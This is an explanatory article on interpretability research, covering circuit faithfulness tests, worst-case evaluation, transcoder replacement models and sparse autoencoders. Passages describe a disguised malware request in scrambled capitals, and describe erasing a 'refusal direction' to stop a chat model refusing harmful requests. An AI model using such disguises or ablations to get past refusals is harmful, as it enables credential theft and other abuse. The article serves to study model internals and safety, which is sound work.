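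Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extracted program as successful if it matched every scored prediction on at least 90% of the test inputs. At least one network generalized to the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 14 formal languages. Extraction succeeded on all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It never succeeded where the networks failed to generalize.

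This suggests that a simplified version is more likely to match the original on new inputs when the original uses a simple general method. However, Huang and colleagues also used inputs of up to 150 tokens to extract the programs. The longer inputs were new to the networks but not to the extraction procedure, so the results don't show whether a program extracted only from short inputs would have matched on long ones. A program could also meet the 90% threshold and still be wrong on one kind of input that makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

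A closer parallel to the held-out tests, in much larger models, comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are supposed to carry out a task. They found a circuit on one version of a task and tested it on another, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest has about 8 billion parameters. Their faithfulness score is

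f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and for an alternative. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit's average gap matches the full model's, and 0 means it does no better than the disabled model.

In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, although only the position of the answer had changed.

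Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. These counts make the problem look somewhat more general than it is, because 101 of the pairs come from the box task. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine of their pairs. Some failures may also be small, since a circuit failed on the other version if it scored lower than that version's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

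They also found that a broader sample can help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while a circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits, so it was probably two mechanisms combined rather than one shared mechanism. The high scores alone could not reveal this, but they showed that one circuit can cover quite different inputs if researchers include both kinds when they look for it.

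## Published circuits tested on their worst inputs

The faithfulness scores that Rai and colleagues used are averages over many prompts, which can hide severe failures on a few of them. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran three circuits published by other researchers on a million combinations of prompts each. The prompts came from the ordinary templates for each task, so the evaluation was adversarial only in which results they chose to examine.

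### Three tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people and then repeats one of them, as in "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model should continue with the other name, Tiffany. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Some of these heads copy the right name and others suppress the repeated one. The paper's own checks supported the explanation but pointed to gaps in it. GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). A faithful circuit would have to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

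The greater-than task also uses GPT-2 small. Given "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 94.

The docstring task uses a four-layer model that has attention but no MLPs. The prompt is a Python function followed by the beginning of its docstring, a note that describes the function's parameters one by one. For example, if the function begins `def port(self, order, match, fields, model, old, parent)` and the docstring has already described `fields` and `model`, the next parameter name should be `old`.

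### Resample ablation

A circuit can't run on its own because its components need input from the rest of the model. Researchers can set the activations outside the circuit to zero, but the model may never have produced those zeros in training. Resample ablation instead replaces these activations with ones from a different prompt.

The tester runs the full model on the clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, and records every component's output on both. In a transformer, components add their outputs to a running total that later components read. The tester then runs the clean prompt again and, for every connection outside the circuit, subtracts the sender's clean output from what the receiver reads and adds the sender's corrupted output. Suppose a head reads 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 from three earlier components, and its connection to the third is not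 in the circuit. If the third component's output on the corrupted prompt was 1, the head now reads 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. Finally, the tester compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's on the clean prompt.

A corrupted IOI prompt usually has three different names. For example, Samuel and Adam go to the garden, and Daniel gives a drink to someone. In the greater-than task, the corrupted year always ends in 01, which rules out almost no answers. A corrupted docstring may describe parameters that the function doesn't have.

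For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, giving a million mixed pairs. Earlier evaluations had restricted which prompts could be paired. In IOI, for instance, both prompts had the same place and object, and in greater-than they had the same event and century. The paper's appendix therefore repeats the test on a million matched pairs that follow the original restrictions. The table gives the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's, in nats.

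| Task | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence of d would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of e^−d. A divergence of 0.59 would then correspond to a probability of 55%, 5.15 to about 0.6%, and 14.64 to less than one in two million.

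### The worst pairs

The worst IOI pair combines the sentence about Tiffany, Sean and the basketball with the one about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. The model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". "Them" would make sense in the corrupted prompt, where Daniel could be giving the drink to both Samuel and Adam, so information from outside the circuit has probably overridden the answer.

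Six of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but activate when a romantic object appears. The ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because the six romantic ones come from only three clean sentences, and one sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss accounts for four of them. But when they grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the highest percentiles, along with some other combinations of object and place. Nobody has yet identified the components responsible.

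In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, whose function has parameters named `file`, `filename` and `files`. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is `file`, which doesn't occur in the clean prompt. The test pairs each corrupted prompt with 1,000 clean ones, so one corrupted prompt that causes failures can account for many of the worst pairs. The authors found no pattern that explained the docstring failures in general.

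The greater-than circuit does much better, and its worst cases are predictable. They have a late clean year, such as 1694, which allows only the five endings from 95 to 99, while the corrupted year, ending in 01, allows 98 different endings. If both prompts led to an even spread over the allowed endings, the divergence between them would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0 nats. For a clean year of 1720, with 79 allowed endings, it would be only 0.2. The observed maximum of 5.31 is higher than this estimate, so the spread can't be even, but the estimate explains why late years come out worst. On the worst matched pair, the model's top prediction after 1520 is 30 and the circuit's is 21, both of which are valid.

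Some of the outputs listed for the worst mixed pairs don't fit the divergences beside them. In a sentence about Allison, Kevin and a necklace, the divergence is 13.50, yet "Allison" is the first choice of both the model and the circuit. If the model was nearly certain of "Allison", the circuit must have given it a probability below one in 700,000. But the top-ranked of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000. The listed outputs come from a second run of the worst pairs through the model and circuit, and something may have differed between the runs. The outputs for the matched pairs are consistent with their divergences, so they are better evidence of how the circuits fail.

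### Whether the test is too harsh

One objection to the mixed pairs is that they change things the original researchers deliberately held fixed. A circuit for choosing between two names may depend on the rest of the model to represent what kind of sentence it is. Replacing the rest of the activations with those from a sentence about a different object and place could disrupt the output even if the researchers correctly explained how the model chooses the name.

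The choice of ablation can largely determine a score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tests a circuit that recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. The circuit's accuracy is 0% under resample ablation, which sets the other components to their activations on a corrupted prompt, but the result is very different when they are set to their average activations. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling pushes the answer towards the wrong sport.

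uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of IOI doesn't mention the object or the place at all, so swapping them shouldn't matter. They also point out that the mixed prompts still follow the same narrow template. How convincing this is depends on the use of the circuit. Somebody who wants to know which heads choose the name should give more weight to the matched pairs. Somebody who wants the circuit to stand in for the model on this task needs it to survive the mixed ones as well.

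The mixed results are also a poor example of a good average hiding rare failures, because the average isn't good. Half of the mixed IOI pairs have a divergence above 5.12 and three quarters are above 4, so a tester would notice the high divergence after a handful of prompts.

The matched IOI pairs are the better example. Half have a divergence below 0.42, but one in a thousand exceeds 3.85, and the maximum is 15 times the mean. In one of the worst pairs, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Seven of the ten worst matched pairs listed involve a kiss or a necklace, which are only two of the dataset's eight objects, so the romantic pattern doesn't depend on mixing the prompts.

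### How many samples a percentile needs

A tester who can't try every pair can still bound a high percentile of the divergence. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do this by sorting n independent results and taking one slightly further up the list than the percentile they want. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, they take the result at position 0.995n, rounded up. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile x_p is

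Pr(x̂_p ≥ x_p) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

Here p is the percentile as a fraction, ε is the margin, x̂_p is the chosen value and F is the cumulative binomial distribution.

With 1,049 samples, the chosen value is the sixth largest. On average, between ten and eleven of the samples will come from the worst 1% of the distribution. There is a 95% chance that at least six do, in which case the sixth largest is one of them and can't be below the 99th percentile. A tester could instead use the largest value, as in the rule of three, which takes only 299 samples, but that value is likely to be much further above the true percentile.

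The paper's bound for the 99.9th percentile takes 31,236 samples, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence. The higher confidence accounts for much of the increase. At 95% confidence, about 10,500 samples would be enough, ten times as many as for the 99th percentile. Running a language model on this many samples takes little compute, so compute is no reason to report only an average.

The samples have to be independent, but the million mixed pairs contain only 1,000 different clean prompts, so the authors suggest counting them as 1,000 samples. For IOI, this gives about 93% confidence that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the observed 99.5th, which is between 9.25 and 10.81.

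A percentile bound doesn't limit the maximum, because it stays the same however bad the cases above it are. Among the million matched IOI pairs, the 99.99th percentile is 5.34, but about a hundred pairs lie above it, the worst at 8.83, and a larger sample might contain a worse one.

The bound also applies only to prompts from the template. The IOI dataset has eight objects, and the authors expect the circuit to do worse on others, such as an atomic bomb. Rai and colleagues changed the template and tested circuits extracted automatically from GPT-2. A circuit found on two-person prompts scored 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. But a score of 0.07 means the circuit barely worked even on two-person prompts, so the drop is weak evidence of how a good IOI circuit would transfer.

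### Circuits with guarantees over a region of inputs

Some researchers try to prove that a circuit matches the model on every input in a defined region, including inputs nobody has run. Such proofs still work only for small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that circuits in image-processing networks match the full model across a region of inputs. The region contains every image that differs from one of three sample images by no more than a small amount at each pixel. They join the model and the circuit into a single network that takes one image and returns both outputs. A verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's outputs, checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a fixed tolerance anywhere in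 the region. To find the circuit, they start from the full network, try removing one component at a time, and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

For comparison, they also ran the same procedure with a check on only the three images. The last column of the table shows how often the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Images | Components in the network | Largest pixel change | Components kept with proof (average) | Circuits without proof that held |
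|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Simulated runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

These regions and networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and if its pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the usual 255 brightness levels. The low percentages in the last column are also less alarming because three images are a very small test. A circuit checked on thousands would probably hold more often.

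Over larger regions, the circuits with a proof soon include nearly the whole network, so they match it but simplify almost nothing, which makes them useless as explanations. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 0.05 in the digits, these circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. For the runways, they kept 7.9 of the 8 filters with changes of only 0.01.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) scales to GPT-2 small by guaranteeing instead that a circuit's components would stay in it if the example data changed slightly. The method repeats the circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keeps only the components that the search selects almost every time. In the main image experiments, the guarantee holds if any one example is added, removed or replaced. It doesn't cover how the circuit behaves on new inputs.

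Anani and colleagues do test that separately and report large gains. On a set of difficult photographs, their circuits reach 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits. But the full model gets only 7% of these photographs right, so their more accurate circuits are less faithful to it. They also test the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

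*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to a proof for a language model. Somani took a model the size of GPT-2 small and removed its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations and make proofs harder. Somani first searched this model in the usual way for small circuits that close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it, and for circuits that do a similar task with brackets. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones (3.5%). The rule of three would have put its failure rate below 1.2%, but the rule didn't apply because the search had chosen the circuit for its success on those first 256 prompts. A later bracket circuit passed all 512 new prompts, but it needed all 144 of the model's attention heads. The best quotation circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt in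 512.

To make a proof possible, Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs and retrained only those heads' remaining weights. The resulting circuit uses one of the programs and has three connections. It provably chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts, even if every number in the final activations shifts by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on those prompts would be enough to confirm its choices, so the proof mainly adds the guarantee for small shifts. Somani claims nothing about the original model or other prompts, and a solver has already found a very short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

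## Anthropic's replacement model on ordinary text and on a disguised request

A published circuit covers one task on prompts from one template, but the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built at Anthropic is meant to work on any text. They trained cross-layer transcoders for two language models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested them mainly on ordinary text. They also published a prompt on which the method fails badly.

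### How the cross-layer transcoder works

At each layer ℓ, the transcoder reads the residual stream x_ℓ, which is the running total of the components' outputs so far, and calculates how active that layer's features are:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then predicts the output of the layer's MLP from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

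ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

A feature in layer 2 has a separate set of output weights for layer 2 and for each later layer. Training adjusts the features in all layers together.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues trained the 18-layer model's transcoder on pretraining text because the model itself was trained only on that kind of text. For Haiku's transcoder, they added fine-tuning data, which is used to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

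### Full and local replacement models

To run the full replacement model, researchers start by running the original model. At each MLP, they compute the transcoder's features from the current residual stream and replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction. Attention works normally. Errors from earlier transcoders affect the inputs to later ones and can grow from layer to layer.

The local replacement model is for a single prompt. Researchers first run the original on that prompt and record its activations. They then put in the transcoder and make two further changes:

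- They freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations, at their recorded values.
- At every token and layer, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2. The local model adds a constant 0.8, so later layers receive exactly 5.0. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also describes the local model as keeping the original MLP outputs through this correction. The local model's final output matches the original model's on every prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point but can be wrong away from it.

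They use the local model to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the prompt led to the output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. A connection's strength is the activity of the source feature multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Error nodes send input to later features, but nobody knows what produced the missing 0.8, so they have no incoming connections and a path traced backwards from the output stops there.

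### What the 50% measures

With the largest transcoder, the full replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of a sample of ordinary text. The sample came from the Pile, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues list five randomly chosen prompts, of which three read like patents and one like film dialogue.

This test is demanding because one serious error at any of the 17 replaced layers can change the answer. If each substitute independently had a 4% chance of changing the top token, agreement over 17 layers would be 0.96^17, or about 50%. Real errors aren't independent, and some will cancel out, but fairly good substitutes for single layers can still add up to a poor substitute for the whole model.

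The choice of prompts also matters, because the filter kept only correct predictions with a confidence below 80%. This removes the effect of easy tokens, which would otherwise dominate the score. Suppose that of 100 tokens in some text, the original model predicts 35 correctly with at least 80% confidence, 20 correctly with less, and 45 wrongly. If the replacement model agrees with it on 98%, 50% and 40% of these groups, their overall agreement is 62%. In legal boilerplate, the split might be 85, 10 and 5, and the same replacement model would score 90%. After the filter, it would score 50% on both texts.

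But the filter also excludes every prompt on which the original is wrong, so we can't tell from the 50% whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes. The agreement score also counts near ties and large errors alike. If the original gives "coupled" a probability of 35% and "connected" 33%, a tiny disturbance will reverse their order. If it gives "coupled" 79%, no rival can have more than 21%, and an error would have to change the ratio between the two almost fourfold to reverse them. The KL divergence that Ameisen and colleagues plot beside the agreement is therefore a useful second measure.

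Neither measure provides much information about rare kinds of text. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts for the attribution graphs, which take longer to compute. A sample of that size has a 77% chance of missing a kind of text that makes up one in a thousand passages.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the normalised reconstruction error, which averaged about 11.5% across layers for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. They don't state which text they used. An average of 21.7% could come from a similar error on every token, or from an error of 20% on 99 tokens in a hundred and 190% on the other one.

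### A malware request in scrambled capitals

One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* asks for an office macro, a small program that runs inside a document. The rest of the request, written in mixed upper and lower case, says the macro should find passwords and send them to somebody else. Letters are also out of order, as in `EtEIaFTxLRS` for "exfiltrates". The model refuses. This was presumably Haiku, since the 18-layer model had no training as an assistant.

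In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but researchers can't trace what activated them, because the paths lead back to error nodes. So the graph doesn't show whether the model decoded the hidden words or reacted to the strange spelling. The difference matters for safety, since a model that refuses only because of odd spelling might comply with a request that is disguised more neatly. Researchers could still look for a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls refusal, without using the transcoder.

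Ameisen and colleagues say the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity poorly here because the prompt is very different from typical ones. They add that, in general, their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model may represent. The first explanation is plausible, but it rests on one prompt, and they show no graph of the same request in plain English. The chat format alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the Haiku transcoder was trained partly on fine-tuning data. Harmful content is also an unlikely cause, because the team could see "harmful request" features receiving input from features for particular kinds of harm. The spelling remains the most likely cause. A researcher could test this by scrambling a plain request one word at a time and measuring whether the error rises.

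### Measuring the error on the prompt itself

The method's best defence is that this failure was easy to see. To build a local replacement model, researchers have to compute the transcoder's error at every token and layer of the prompt. They can therefore measure the error on a disguised request itself, rather than assume that a good average on web text carries over to it. In the malware example, the error nodes gave them reason not to trust the graph.

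Ameisen and colleagues use this to compute two scores for each graph. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error. The table gives both scores for one prompt, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", with two kinds of transcoder.

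| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal while the replacement scores are far apart, so a researcher who looked only at completeness could easily miss a poor fit. The replacement scores differ more because they count only paths that are free of errors at every step. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they account for 64% of the influence along a path of two steps but only 41% along a path of four. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps on another prompt, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

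*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports a good test of whether these scores detect a misfit. Researchers changed a fact stored in a language model's weights but kept using a transcoder trained before the edit. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and also fell on paraphrases. Completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about neighbouring facts. The replacement score therefore detected the misfit, but only on prompts that involved the edited fact.

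The researchers also trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activations from general wiki text, but the replacement score did not recover. Presumably, the edited fact appears so rarely in general text that learning it would barely reduce the transcoder's training loss. This experiment changed the model rather than the style of the prompts, so it isn't a direct parallel to the scrambled request. Still, it suggests that more training on ordinary text may not fix a rare mismatch.

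Someone still has to find the prompt before they can measure its error. A company could run the transcoder alongside its model in daily use and flag every prompt with a high error. But misspelled homework and obscure languages would probably also have high errors, so people would have to sort through many harmless prompts, and the check would come only after an attacker had sent the prompt. A tester could instead search in advance for prompts that make the error as large as possible, which would be a better test than sampling more web text.

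### When the error is small but the mechanism is different

A small error on a prompt also doesn't show mechanistic faithfulness, which is Ameisen and colleagues' term for the transcoder reaching the answer in the same way as the original. They warn that a transcoder could have zero error on the training distribution and large errors elsewhere, because two different procedures can agree on all the training text and still give different outputs on other inputs. Researchers have also shown this with a toy network that computes absolute values.

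*Circuit Tracing* contains a possible example with an ordinary prompt, `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, which the model should complete with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders has a path through seven Copenhagen features in succession and shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder compresses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, from which they can write directly to all later ones. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model uses the back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the cross-layer graph leaves it out. The reconstruction error wouldn't reveal this omission, because both versions can produce the same MLP outputs.

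Frozen attention leaves another gap in the graph. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the correct answer is option B, 1945. The graph shows a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" contributing to the answer "B". The model used attention to select that option, and the local model copies the attention from the original run. The graph therefore doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, and no error node marks the omission.

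To test the mechanism more directly, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. They changed one token at a time, either by altering an earlier feature or by pushing the activations in a direction to which a feature is sensitive or in a random direction. They kept attention frozen in both models. The two models agree exactly when nothing is changed, so any disagreement comes from how they respond to the change.

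One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Even if the local model gave each effect the best size for its direction, a similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so most of the error probably comes from the direction. For other starting layers and types of change, similarity one layer on ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

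Over further layers, the direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling is part of the cause, since the original model would normally adjust it after a change. Larger dictionaries scored better on reconstruction error, the usual measure of fidelity, but did slightly worse on direction and could do much worse on size.

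Other results are more favourable. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation with the graph's predictions was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. In their case studies, suppressing a group of features usually had the expected effect. But they often chose the layer where the effect was largest, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output. Direct effects between two features are almost certain to appear in such an experiment, so only the later, indirect effects really test the graph. The evidence supports broad claims, such as that features for "Digital" help to produce the D in an acronym, better than it supports exact predictions about what a change will do ten layers later.

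*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another check, which doesn't require changing individual features. Researchers run the transcoders in three ways: with the original model's activations as inputs, with activations that already contain errors from earlier layers, and with only one layer replaced at a time. A transcoder that exactly copied each MLP's computation would give similar results in all three. If it does well only when earlier errors are present, it may have learned to compensate for them, which the original MLP would not be expected to do. Similar results on ordinary text would not show how the transcoders behave on other inputs.

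### Which inputs researchers used in 2026

In several 2026 papers that use replacement models or their scores, the fidelity figures come mostly from random samples or from the prompts under study. They are only a sample of the field, and other researchers may well test harder inputs.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses replacement scores from 30 random representative prompts to compare transcoders with the model's own neurons, with only some of those neurons kept active. An MLP with all its neurons active scores a perfect 1.0 without being any simpler, so the score is informative only alongside the number of active features. Even if all 30 prompts had gone well, by the rule of three, the failure rate on prompts of the same kind could still be as high as about 10%.

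*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures fidelity on the studied tasks themselves, with 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process and each size of model. The replacement for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the much lower 50% in *Circuit Tracing*, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ, and the 50% excluded easy tokens. Testing on the studied prompts is sensible because the conclusions are about those prompts. But the paper also takes the 98.7% to rule out a bad transcoder as the reason one type of circuit was missing from the smallest model. Top-token agreement can't rule that out, since the transcoder could reach the same token through a different computation.

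*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports tests of transcoders in image classifiers, using test images from the same datasets the transcoders were trained on. These classifiers divide an image into patches and use one extra token to summarise it. Accuracy hardly changed when the transcoders replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token at every layer. Errors built up much more when they did the same for the patches in early layers, which fits the compounding that Ameisen and colleagues describe for text.

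In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1, which turns random noise into a picture in several steps. They built local replacement models with frozen attention and stored errors. To test what the resulting graphs suggested, they changed features and had annotators compare the pictures made with and without the change. Only the MLPs that contained the changed features ran on transcoders, so these comparisons don't test a full replacement. The inputs to each MLP change from one step to the next, so they gave the transcoders the step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text part of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The researchers knew about this shift in advance and could design for it, but they couldn't do the same for an attacker's disguise.

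A more convincing test on an unusual input comes from chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced both the MLPs and the attention of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with sparse components. They trained these components on positions from Lichess games and measured fidelity on randomly sampled positions. The components explained more than 60% of the variance at every layer, which leaves a normalised error of up to 40%.

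Lin and colleagues then examined a position in which the program misses a checkmate in one move. Such mistakes are rare. The program solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without looking ahead, so a random sample would contain few of them. In this position, it gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8%. The sparse components suggested that one of the program's own pawns, irrelevant to the checkmate, was making it play too cautiously. The probability rose to 91.7% when they removed the pawn, and to 90.6% when they left it on the board but switched off the feature that detects it. The close match is good evidence that the feature does what they think it does in this position, and this evidence doesn't depend on the substitutes' average performance. They could run this check because they already had a position in which the program went wrong.

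## Dictionaries trained on web text and tested on refusals and other tasks

With the disguised malware request, researchers could see that the transcoder had missed something, but not what. Refusals allow a more exact test because researchers can find a chat model's refusal direction without a dictionary, then check how much of it a dictionary reproduces.

### The refusal direction

To find the direction, researchers run harmful and harmless instructions through the model, record the activations x at the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

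r = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts)

They can then erase the direction by removing each activation's component along it:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Here u is r scaled to length 1. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which erasing the direction stopped a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

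In 2024, interpretability researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so both SAEs' training data included the markers around a user's message. The table gives their scores on the usual measures.

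| Trained on | Tested on | Active features | Variance explained | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

Loss recovered compares the rise in loss caused by the SAE with the rise from setting the layer's activations to zero, which is about 10 nats here. Because that second rise is so large, the two SAEs score almost the same on chat text, even though the Pile SAE adds 0.11 nats more loss than the other. These scores show that the Pile SAE is somewhat worse on chat text in general, but not that it is missing anything in particular.

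The team then passed the activations from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. They compared the result, r̂, with the true direction, r, using cosine similarity, which ignores length, and relative error, ‖r − r̂‖²/‖r‖², which also depends on length. For example, if r̂ points in the same direction as r but is half as long, the cosine similarity is 1 and the relative error is 0.25. The chat SAE did clearly better on both measures.

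The gap was most striking when the team used only a few features. They ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, kept the top few, and fitted a combination of them to the true direction. A single feature from the chat SAE came closer to that direction than 32 features from the Pile SAE.

That chat feature is active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The top-ranked Pile feature is often active at the end of the assistant's replies and has no obvious connection with refusal. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction seems to represent harm in general, since it responds to words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The team suspects that web text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE limited to 32,768 features doesn't learn one for them.

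To test causation, the team took the feature from each SAE whose direction was closest to the refusal direction and erased that feature's direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the chat SAE's feature prevented more refusals than erasing the Pile SAE's, and slightly more than erasing the true refusal direction. However, the team only counted refusals, and the model is so small that its harmful answers were often useless.

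They also trained two SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on Pile text. The training text therefore mattered more than the choice of model, at least for this small model and with one SAE per combination.

### Why the average barely changes

A made-up example shows how little a missing direction can affect the usual scores. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, each conversation has 200 tokens, and the refusal direction matters on five tokens of each harmful one. The direction then matters on one token in 4,000. If it accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens, an SAE that drops it leaves an extra 0.0025% of the total variance unexplained. The Pile SAE left 24.6% of the variance on chat text unexplained, about 10,000 times as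 much.

But the effect on the model's behavior could be large, because erasing this one direction can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The team measured the direction separately, but a tester who didn't know about it would have no reason to look for it.

### Moving a dictionary from a base model to a chat model

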